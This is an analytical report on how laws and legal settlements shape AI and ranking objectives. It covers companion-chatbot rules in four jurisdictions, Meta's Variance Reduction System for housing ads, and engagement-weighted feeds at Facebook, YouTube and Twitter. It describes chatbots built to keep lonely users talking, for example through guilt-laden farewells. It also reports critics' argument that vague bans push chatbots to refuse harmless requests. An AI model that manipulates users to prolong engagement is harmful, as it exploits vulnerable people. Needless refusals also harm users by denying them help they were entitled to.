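The bill originally came much closer to regulating the training objective. California Assembly's *SB 243*, an analysis for a legislative committee, describes a clause under which operators would have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Unpredictable rewards are what make slot machines hard to leave. California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) shows that the July 3, 2025 version still targeted engagement strategies that manipulate users emotionally. The enacted law has no such clause.

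Legislators also weakened the bill by replacing third-party audits with self-reporting and dropping the three-hour reminders for users not known to be minors, and some supporters then withdrew, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. Morgan Lewis (2026) warns companies that complying with California's law won't be enough in Washington or Oregon, because both have stronger rules on manipulative engagement.

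A developer can meet most of California's requirements with a timer, a pop-up and a system for detecting suicidal messages, without changing the reward used in training. Breaches are also easy to prove, since logs show whether a reminder appeared after three hours. The figures companies report on crisis referrals will be harder to interpret. If referrals double in a year, the company's detection may have improved, its chatbot may be upsetting more people, or it may just have more users.

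Some of the steps China requires do apply to training. Providers must make their models' output safer through methods such as negative sampling, in which a model learns from examples of what to avoid, and adversarial training, in which it is trained on attempts to make it misbehave. A developer could use both methods to reduce manipulative farewells. But the rule doesn't require training on examples of such farewells, so a company might focus instead on the political content that the same rules prohibit.

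The final text also makes training more important for handling crises. The draft required preset reply templates for high-risk situations and required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke clearly of suicide. The final version drops both requirements. Providers must instead generate calming content for users in extreme distress and, if a life is at risk, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. OpenAI's work with clinicians suggests how a developer could train a model to write such replies.

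The draft would have required separate consent before a provider trained on any user interaction data, but the final rule requires it only for interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information. A provider can therefore still use ordinary chats to learn which replies keep people talking, as long as it follows China's other data laws and doesn't make dependence its goal.

### The chatbot that will miss its user

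Suppose a user tells her companion chatbot that she has to go to bed, and it replies that it will miss her. Many people would find this sweet, but others would think the chatbot was making a lonely person feel guilty about sleeping. The four laws treat the reply differently.

| Law | If she is an adult | If she is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules | Probably lawful if the conversation then ends | The same, but the service can't offer her a virtual partner or relative at all |
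| Washington's HB 2225 | Probably lawful | Possibly a manipulative technique, if the reply simulates loneliness or guilt |
| California's SB 243 | Lawful | Lawful, with a break reminder every three hours |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Lawful unless it is part of manipulation likely to cause significant harm | The same test, but the law also protects her from exploitation of her age |

段, 王 and colleagues (2026), four lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that China's rules target improper manipulation through simulated emotion rather than emotional expression itself. On their reading, one affectionate farewell shouldn't be a breach. But once the user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly, and the final text of the rules adds that it mustn't obstruct her by continuing the interaction. If the chatbot follows its farewell with a question about her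 day, the company may be in breach whatever it intended.

In Washington, whether the reply is allowed for a minor depends on how lonely it sounds and whether it helps to prolong an emotional relationship. "I'll miss you, sleep well" is milder than "I'll be all alone until you're back", and adding "talk tomorrow?" might also count as prompting a minor to return for companionship. For users of any age, the bill requires reasonable measures against output that conflicts with the notice that the chatbot isn't human. A chatbot can say "I'll miss you" without claiming to be a person, so it seems a stretch to argue on an adult's behalf that the phrase conflicts with the notice because only a being with feelings can miss someone.

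California's abandoned clause on encouraging more use might have applied to both users. A European regulator would struggle to link a single goodnight message to significant harm, but would have a better case against a chatbot that pleaded with a depressed teenager every night until she stopped sleeping. Europe's maximum fine is also much larger, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

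A developer could test whether the affectionate farewell is just friendly by randomly assigning users different farewells and counting how many send another message after saying goodbye. The developer could keep the affectionate farewell with little concern if it made no difference, but if it kept one user in ten online, it would be acting as an obstacle to leaving. A company trying to increase engagement would run the same experiment and choose the farewell that kept more users online, so the choice a company made after seeing the results would be good evidence of its purpose.

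### What the companies changed

China's rules had an effect before they came into force. ByteDance's Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot with over 300 million monthly users, was due to remove its custom companions on July 15, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Alibaba's Qwen began removing similar features on July 10, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so in June. Users had about ten days' notice of the July 15 shutdowns, as Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports, and many protested at losing their chat histories.

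Press reports on the shutdowns describe companies removing features, not retraining models. Removing a feature is a product safeguard, so any habit of flattery that Doubao's underlying model had learned would remain. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by Economic Information Daily, expects the rules to move companies away from maximising engagement and towards healthier kinds of interaction. The shutdowns don't yet show this shift, because a company can close a feature without working out how to make it healthier.

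The fines are too small to explain the shutdowns. Even when a breach harms someone's life or health, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering a service, which costs a large company far more. They appear to have been enforcing other rules strictly already. Shanghai's internet regulator reported removing more than 14,000 non-compliant user-built chatbots, according to Maynard's *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*.

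In the United States, California's law encourages changes like OpenAI's break reminders and age prediction, neither of which changes what the model learns. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025, two months before California's governor signed the law, so the law didn't require them. The company added age prediction later, while also facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, so it's hard to say how much the law contributed. Washington's law, which has more to do with training, gives operators until 2027 to prepare.

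### Whether vague bans make chatbots cold

Critics of these laws worry that companies will respond to vague bans by making chatbots refuse harmless requests. In a comment to Washington's legislators, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), Reason Foundation objected to vague definitions and asked for testable requirements based on concrete product features. "Excessive praise" is one term the bill doesn't define clearly. A 14-year-old who shows a chatbot her first short story needs some encouragement, and a company can't tell from the bill how much is too much. If the company can be sued for making its chatbot too warm but not for making it too cold, it may train its model to be cold.

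Even a good classifier can flag mostly harmless farewells. Suppose one farewell in 1,000 is manipulative, and a filter catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 farewells, it would flag 90 manipulative ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 96% of the farewells it flagged would be harmless. These errors matter little if the chatbot just gives a plainer goodbye, but they matter a good deal to a teenager who wants to discuss loneliness if the chatbot refuses to talk about it at all.

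Some evidence from China supports the critics. The rules there forbid virtual partners only for minors, but ByteDance and Alibaba removed custom companions for adults too, and both cited uncertainty about the rules, according to Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*. Losing the feature is worse for users than a few unnecessary refusals.

Defenders of the laws can reply that Washington's list is more specific than the critics suggest. Most people can recognise a chatbot that feigns abandonment when a child logs off, and a developer can test for this behaviour. The duty to take reasonable measures also leaves room for mistakes. Companies also have commercial reasons not to make their chatbots too cold, because Meta's data on hearts showed that users dislike refusals.

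Companies can evade a precise rule by following its wording and reaching the same result another way. A ban on the phrase "I'll miss you" would be easy to test, but a model would soon learn a substitute, such as saying that the evening will feel long. A broad ban with published examples of both forbidden and acceptable replies would be harder to evade and would still give developers something to train on. Fan Kefeng, deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, has called for supporting standards to accompany China's rules. If those standards included examples of acceptable affection, companies would have less reason to close a service out of uncertainty about what the rules allow.

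## How a discrimination settlement became a reward function at Meta

Chatbot laws mostly leave developers to work out what a rule means for training. But in a US case about housing ads on Facebook, the government and Meta, Facebook's owner, agreed on numerical targets. Meta's engineers then published the reward function they had written to meet those targets, and outside researchers tested the result on real ads.

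### From a complaint to a percentage

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing, including in housing ads. Facebook had faced complaints about discriminatory ads since 2016, according to Reuters (2022). In 2019, the US housing department charged the company with discrimination. Meta chose to have a federal court hear the charge, so the case passed to the Justice Department, as RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept. Of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads* reports.

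Meta had already settled with a civil rights group, the National Fair Housing Alliance, in 2019 and limited how advertisers could target housing ads. But targeting only determines who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's delivery system then chooses among those people, partly by predicting who will click. If people of different races have clicked on different ads in the past, a landlord who sets no targeting limits can still end up with a mostly white audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies that found such skew, including one that found bias persisting after the 2019 settlement.

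The settlement of June 2022 therefore covered delivery as well as targeting. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. That sum was trivial for Meta, but the other terms were more demanding. Meta had to withdraw Special Ad Audiences, a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers, from housing ads. It also had to build a system, which it called the Variance Reduction System, to bring the makeup of the audience that saw a housing ad closer to that of the audience that could have seen it.

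Variance here doesn't have its usual statistical meaning. Let $e_g$ be group $g$'s share of the eligible audience and $d_g$ its share of the ad's impressions, where an impression is one showing of the ad to one person. Then

$$\text{Variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40% of impressions go to men and 60% to women. Each group's share is off by 0.1, and the variance is half the sum of those gaps, or 0.1. The sum is halved because it counts every misplaced impression twice, once as missing from one group and once as extra in the other. A variance of 0.1 means Meta would have to move 10% of the impressions to match the eligible shares.

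Meta calculates the eligible shares from users who fit the advertiser's criteria and saw at least one ad in the past 30 days, giving more weight to those who saw more ads. If 500 men and 500 women qualify but the women saw twice as many ads, the eligible shares are one third men and two thirds women. Imana and colleagues say the weighting is based on ads of every kind, but Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked Meta's compliance, says in its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that it is based only on housing ads. If only housing ads count, some of the old skew in housing ads would carry over into the standard for new ones.

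Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't ask for their race, so it estimates race from surname and zip code using census statistics. It adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

In January 2023, the court adopted targets that Meta and the Justice Department had agreed on. The targets apply to coverage, which is the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a limit. The table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results that Guidehouse verified for the last four months of 2023.

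| Group and limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

The December targets then stayed in force until the settlement ended. A second, slightly lower set covered ads with at least 300 impressions.

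A duty not to discriminate had become a percentage that software could calculate every few hours. Nobody has yet done the same for China's ban on making dependence a goal, partly because counting impressions is much easier than measuring dependence. But the percentage is much looser than the duty. If Black users make up 10% of an ad's eligible audience, Meta could show the ad to none of them and the variance would be only 10%, within the wider limit.

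### The multiplier in the auction

When someone scrolls to a space for an ad, Meta runs an auction among the ads that could fill it. Imana and colleagues give the formula for an ad's total value as the advertiser's bid, times the estimated chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, plus a score for the ad's quality. The Variance Reduction System multiplies the first part by a number $m$:

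$$\text{total value} = m \times \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality}$$

In an invented example, a landlord bids $4 for a click, and Meta estimates that a certain man has a 2% chance of clicking and a certain woman 1%. Multiplying the bid by each chance and adding a quality score worth one cent makes the ad worth 9 cents in the man's auction and 5 cents in the woman's. If the best rival ad is worth 7 cents in both, the man sees the landlord's ad and the woman doesn't. Applying a multiplier of 1.5 to the 4 cents from the woman's predicted click would tie the ad with its rival, and a multiplier of 2 would raise its total to 9 cents and win her auction. The multiplier changes how much Meta's prediction counts, but the prediction itself stays at 1%.

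Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* that the multipliers are fixed numbers Meta derived from past auctions. The upward multiplier would have put a housing ad at the top of about 40% of past auctions, and the downward one would have put it at the bottom of about 85%. At these settings, the system can more reliably keep an ad from being shown to someone than get it shown to them.

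### The controller and its reward

A small neural network, which Meta calls a controller, decides when to use the multiplier. Its first input is a list of numbers summarising the user's activity, which comes from a model that predicts clicks. Meta leaves out data that directly states a user's sex or race, and any data derived from it. The second input is whether the ad has so far reached each group too often or too seldom, but not by how much.

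Meta trained the controller with reinforcement learning. Its reward for a batch of impressions is

$$R = -\sum_g \operatorname{sign}(v_g)\, n_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of impressions that went to group $g$ in the batch, and $v_g$ is the group's delivered share minus its eligible share when the batch began. If women have had too few impressions, $v_g$ is negative for women and positive for men, so each impression to a woman adds one point and each impression to a man takes one away. A batch of ten with seven women and three men scores 4.

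Meta calculates the reward only for whole batches, so the controller gets no direct measure of each user's contribution. Timmaraju and colleagues solved this by training it to give every user a score, so that the scores in a batch add up to the batch's reward. One batch reveals very little, but over many batches, users whose activity is typical of women end up with positive scores when women are the under-served group. The controller then raises the bid for users with positive scores. It never receives a user's sex as an input, but it can work only by learning which patterns of activity tend to go with being a woman.

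Meta trained one controller for sex and another for race, using a simulator that replayed logged auctions with random adjustments. In live auctions, the system raises a bid only when both controllers would raise it. Otherwise, one version leaves the bid unchanged and another lowers it. Suppose an ad has reached too few women and too few Black users, and the next person who could see it is a Black man. The race controller would raise the bid but the sex controller wouldn't, so according to the paper's description, the second version would make him less likely to see the ad.

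Timmaraju and colleagues compared the two versions in a two-week A/B test. The version that could only raise bids cut the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The version that could also lower bids cut it by 76% and 54%. Race was harder to balance in both versions, which may be why Meta's targets for race are lower.

In one sense, Meta changed the training objective. Because of the settlement, its ad system now includes a model rewarded only for balancing audiences. But Meta didn't retrain the older model that predicts what users will do, and the paper classes the new system as "post-processing", a correction applied to another model's output. The change is therefore easy to reverse, since the old skew would return the same day if Meta fixed every multiplier at 1.

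The reward also doesn't measure how many different people saw the ad, what the advertiser paid for each of them, or whether total impressions rose or fell.

### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues, of Princeton and the University of Southern California, tested the system as ordinary advertisers, without access to Meta's data. Meta can reject housing ads that lack a housing label, so they used ads for other things and ran each one twice, once labelled as housing, which turns the system on, and once without the label. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They chose most of these because earlier work or common stereotypes suggested that delivery would be skewed.

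Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina's public voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, but it does report their region. The researchers therefore took only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from the others, which let them infer viewers' race from their region. Six ads, two characteristics and three audiences made 36 pairs.

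The system worked by the settlement's measure. It reduced variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests for race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance for sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the system.

Outsiders can't see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the ads that ran with the system on. This method tends to make those ads look closer to the target than they were. But they also estimated the shares from how many people in each group Meta had matched to real accounts. The first method gave 42% Black and 58% white, and the second gave 43% and 57%, so the conclusion probably holds.

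With the system on, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. None of the test ads was for a home, so the cost could be different for landlords. Meta doesn't tell them how the system changes their bids.

### What the targets allow

Imana and colleagues also examined how Meta could meet the targets without helping anyone. The simplest way is possible because Meta counts impressions instead of people. In their example, an algorithm shows an ad for a flat once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women saw the ad.

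Meta could also equalise the shares by showing the ad less. Suppose men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, and an ad gets 600 impressions among men and 400 among women. Cutting the men's impressions to 400 brings the variance from 10% to zero without showing the ad to any more women. Researchers call this levelling down. It happened in four of the six tests of the hair-product ad, where turning the system on reduced the number of people reached in both groups. The published multipliers may help explain this, since the downward one is more reliable than the upward one.

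The targets also count all ads equally, whatever their size. Meta may let 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit for race, and the settlement doesn't stop it from choosing the largest ones. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes data on spending and impressions, and found that the largest 19% had 78.9% of the impressions. If Meta chose the exempt ads at random, they would have only about 19% of impressions.

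This calculation doesn't show that Meta exempted large ads, and housing ads may vary less in size than political ones. Guidehouse's results are weak evidence that it didn't. In late 2023, 82.3% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within the 10% limit for race, compared with 81.3% of those with at least 300. If Meta had exempted larger ads, the first figure should be lower than the second. But 1,000 impressions is still a small campaign, and larger ads are more likely to meet the limit anyway because chance affects their shares less. A breakdown for ads with a million impressions would settle the question, but Guidehouse's report didn't include one.

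The metric misses some kinds of discrimination. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) of the advocacy group Upturn points out that the system covers only sex and race, although the Fair Housing Act also covers other characteristics, such as disability and national origin. It also doesn't account for combinations of sex and race. If an ad's eligible audience were divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, Meta could give half the impressions to Black men and half to white women. The variance would be zero for both sex and race, but no Black woman would have seen the ad.

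Most of these gaps would be easy to close in principle. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring people reached instead of impressions, and setting separate coverage targets for small and large ads. They also suggest barring the system from reducing an ad's total impressions. In terms of the reward, that would limit levelling down, much as Safe RLHF limits harmfulness.

### What Guidehouse could see

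Meta proposed Guidehouse as the independent reviewer and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta gave the firm a table listing each housing ad's potential and actual impressions by group and the variance Meta had calculated for it. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage, and in the report on late 2023 its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly.

This match shows that Meta did its sums correctly, but not that the counts were right, because Guidehouse had no records of individual users or impressions for the period and didn't run test ads as Imana and colleagues did. Guidehouse also got no information on what advertisers paid, so it couldn't have discovered that their costs had risen. When the Justice Department announced the targets, it said Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, and that the court would settle disputes.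 But the targets concerned only variance and coverage, so Meta could argue that cost information wasn't necessary.

Guidehouse also invented a million users and 1,000 housing ads, had Meta run them through parts of its measurement process, and compared the results with its own. This work led Meta to discover a fault. To estimate who was eligible for an ad, Meta's software was meant to sample 6,000 users, or everyone if the audience was smaller. In late 2023, about 10% of the samples had fewer than three quarters of the users requested, and no alert had gone off. Guidehouse calculated that the fault could have inflated coverage by at most 0.13 percentage points. Meta had beaten every target by at least 1.2 points, so it still passed, but it might not have found the fault without an outside reviewer.

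Guidehouse also looked at whether the random noise that Meta adds for privacy made the results look better than they were. Meta presented evidence that the noise tends to increase measured variance, which would make the targets slightly harder to meet. Imana and colleagues raise a different concern, that Meta could blame the noise if an outsider's figures disagreed with its own.

### Where Meta acted voluntarily

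The settlement covered only housing ads, but Meta went further. The company announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (Cormican, 2022) that it would withdraw the Special Ad Audiences tool from job and credit ads too. In October 2023, it extended the Variance Reduction System to both kinds of ads in the United States, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023).

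Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair-product ad with each label for three audiences. They estimated that a balanced audience would have been 42% Black.

| Label on the ad | Court-approved targets | Regular outside review | Black users' share of the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Yes | Yes | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | No | No | 55–60% |
| None | No | No | 60–65% |

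For the employment and credit labels, variance stayed above 10% every time, so these ads would have failed the housing standard. The shares were slightly lower than with no label, so the system may have had some effect, but it was much weaker than for housing.

This result comes from a single shampoo ad, which was unrealistic as a job ad. But it was just as unrealistic when the researchers labelled it as housing, and the system worked then. Meta says it uses the same framework for housing, job and credit ads. The most likely explanation is that Meta applies it less strictly where no court has set a target, perhaps to spare advertisers the extra cost. Meta hasn't published targets for job and credit ads, so it hasn't broken any promise that an outsider could check.

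One of the two voluntary steps is easier to check than the other, which matters for judging other promises by AI companies. An advertiser can easily see whether Special Ad Audiences has gone from the menu, but a system that adjusts bids can be on and do very little, and only an experiment will reveal that. Checking Meta's promise to retrain its chatbots for teenagers also requires an experiment.

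### Splitting the budget instead

To test whether the extra cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared this with a single $20 campaign using Meta's system, again in 36 pairs. In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group, so each person cost less to reach.

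A likely reason is that each small campaign can still target the people in its group who are cheapest to reach and most interested. Meta's system pays more to win some users and gives up others who would have been cheap to reach. Splitting the budget is also easier to explain to a landlord or a judge than a neural network's adjustments.

This method has drawbacks too. Imana and colleagues point out that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, and they don't present the method as a finished solution. Landlords couldn't use it themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options that relate to race or sex. Meta would have to split the budget for them using its own estimates, as the researchers suggest. It would then be sorting people by estimated race before deciding which ads to show them, and Meta designed its system to avoid using anyone's race directly.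 A civil rights lawyer might reasonably prefer the more expensive method for that reason. But the experiment shows that a company can meet a legal target in more than one way, and that its choice can leave users and advertisers worse off than necessary.

### After June 27, 2026

The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, four years after the settlement took effect. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department seems to have announced what happened next, so it's unclear whether Meta still runs the system at the same strength, or at all.

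Public updates had become scarce well before then. In December 2023, Meta promised to post the reviewer's reports on its page as they came out, but in mid-July 2026 that promise was still the page's latest entry. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest from the end of 2024.

Meta's rules for advertisers, at least, didn't change much. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, compared the June 28 and August 1 versions of Meta's help page on special ad categories and found changes in only two of the page's 39 sentences. According to Meta, advertisers in the United States have also had to label ads for financial products and services since January 2025, a wider category than credit. But the labels only identify the type of ad, and Meta could keep them while weakening the system.

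Meta still has a legal reason to keep the system on for housing. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that a practice can violate the Fair Housing Act through its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. That reason is now weaker for credit. National Law Review's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and “Unfair Discrimination” Theories* reports that the Federal Trade Commission will no longer bring cases based on effects alone. The federal consumer finance regulator removed such claims from its credit rules in July 2026, but opponents are challenging the change in court.

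Anyone can check whether the system still works by repeating the experiment. The original used 72 ads, in 36 pairs, at $20 each, so the advertising would cost $1,440. If ads labelled as housing were as skewed as unlabelled ones, it would mean that Meta had stopped, or nearly stopped, correcting them once nobody was checking.

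## How social media feeds were retuned under pressure

Meta's housing settlement changed who saw certain ads on Facebook. The public has also criticized the separate system that ranks posts. Outsiders know more about that system than about the rewards used to train most chatbots, because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021 that included the ranking weights.

### How a feed scores a post

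When someone opens a feed, the platform has far more posts than it can show. For each one, models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely this user is to click, comment, share or keep watching. The platform multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

$$S = \sum_j w_j\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the estimated chance of action $j$ (or, for viewing time, the expected number of minutes) and $w_j$ is how much the platform values it. The posts with the highest scores appear first. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm used ten such predictions, including whether the user would reply, retweet or spend at least two minutes on a tweet, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

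The weights in a feed play the same role as reward weights in a chatbot, so changing them changes the objective. This is also much quicker than retraining a chatbot, because the models that predict behaviour can stay as they are and the new weights affect the next post anyone sees.

In early 2018, Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a comment of roughly five or more words 30 points. Suppose one friend posts a photo of a puppy and another shares an article about immigration. The photo has a 40% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment that long, so it scores 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. The article has a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of an "angry" reaction and a 3% chance of a comment that long, so it scores 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.15 and ranks first. If every action counted for one point, the photo would rank first, with 0.41 to the article's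 0.12.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook announced this approach in January 2018 under the name "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It had spent the previous year defending itself over Russia's use of the platform during the 2016 US election. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends and family. He predicted that the change would reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

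In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in the internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared users might eventually leave. The change suited both the critics and the business, so it's hard to say how much the criticism contributed.

According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook chose the weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and learned that they cared more about who responded than about how. Facebook therefore multiplied an interaction's points by 0.5 if the people involved were connected only by a shared group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Staff also studied experiments in which some posts had received extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people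 would write. Comments may therefore have received a high weight partly because they keep people posting, which is a form of engagement.

By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. More people used Facebook daily, and comments fell more slowly. According to an internal note from 2019, MSI also increased revenue and time spent on the News Feed, although Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform as a whole declined. But when MSI seemed to be reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, staff suggested relying on it less and recommending more video. By the end of September 2018, Facebook had identified 11 countries for this approach.

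In repeated internal surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. The head of BuzzFeed complained that the publisher's most divisive posts were the ones that spread. According to an internal memo from November 2018, links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative.

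This evidence doesn't quite prove that the weights made posts on Facebook angrier. The memo found only a correlation, and parties that run negative campaigns have a reason to blame the platform. Facebook's spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The company's tests of one component are stronger evidence. "Downstream MSI" raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. When staff reduced this component for posts about civic matters and health, less false content spread.

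Facebook adopted that fix for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI in the name of users' well-being, but protecting that measure was now a reason not to make the feed less divisive. In August 2021, after criticism over the riot at the US Capitol and surveys of users, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts.

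The "angry" emoji got more attention. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* revealed that it had counted for five likes since 2017. Facebook later cut it to 1.5 points and then, around October 2020, planned to cut it to zero. A document from that July shows that staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 was "more externally defendable". Cutting it to zero had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog summary of the Post's findings. It wouldn't change the order of the posts in the invented example above either. The article would still score 0.95 against the puppy's 0.70, because most of the article's score comes from comments. The weight on comments would have to fall from 30 to below 17.5 for the puppy to come first.

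Outsiders could see some effects of MSI as they happened. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 46% at Breitbart and 12% at ABC News compared with the previous six months. A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab (2021) found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. But they could not have worked out from these effects that a comment counted as much as 30 likes, or that Facebook had tested a remedy and limited its use.

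### YouTube's changes

YouTube has changed its objective more than once. It originally favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012, it switched to watch time. Suppose 10% of people who see the thumbnail of a misleading video click on it and leave after 20 seconds, while 5% click on an honest one and stay for six minutes. The misleading video gets twice as many clicks, but averages 2 seconds of watch time per person who sees the thumbnail, compared with 18 for the honest one.

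Watch time is also a flawed measure, because people watch things they later regret. So YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings everyone else would give. It then used satisfaction as well as watch time to rank videos. A star rating still measures user approval, but viewers give it after watching the video, when they have a chance to reflect.

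In January 2019, after criticism that it was leading people to conspiracy theories, YouTube said it would recommend "borderline" content less often, such as videos claiming that the earth is flat or promoting fake miracle cures. It used people's judgements of sample videos to train a system that identifies such content. A video could now lose its place in the recommendations even if the viewer would probably have watched it to the end.

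That December, YouTube reported that Americans were spending 70% less time on average watching borderline videos it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Outsiders could record what YouTube recommended to test accounts, but they couldn't check this figure without YouTube's viewing data and its list of borderline videos. The figure also leaves out people who found the videos in other ways. Milli and colleagues cite studies showing that users often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites, which suggests that YouTube's recommendations were only part of the problem.

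### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Platforms often defend engagement ranking by arguing that people choose what they like. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking chose for each user, while covering the page so the user couldn't see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

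The table shows how the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking differed from the latest tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets normally vary. If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the latest tweets.

| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
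| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How the reader felt about political opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter's internal experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So for political tweets, as for Facebook's divisive posts, what increased engagement differed from what users said they preferred.

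Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each user by choosing the ten tweets the user most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's selection, mainly because users had left out tweets by their political opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between tweets a user wanted equally by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without this side effect. Asking users what they want can therefore improve a feed, but it doesn't settle how the feed should treat content that users enjoy but that hurts other people.

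The third timeline was a simulation that nobody used, and half of its tweets came from the engagement ranking. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users in general, and the study measured their reactions to single tweets. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about the other party. The Twitter study's evidence on what the ranking selects is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the ranking changes people's politics.

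### What European law requires of a feed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters they use to rank content. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to minors or to mental health, and offer at least one version of each feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Independent auditors check these platforms' compliance every year.

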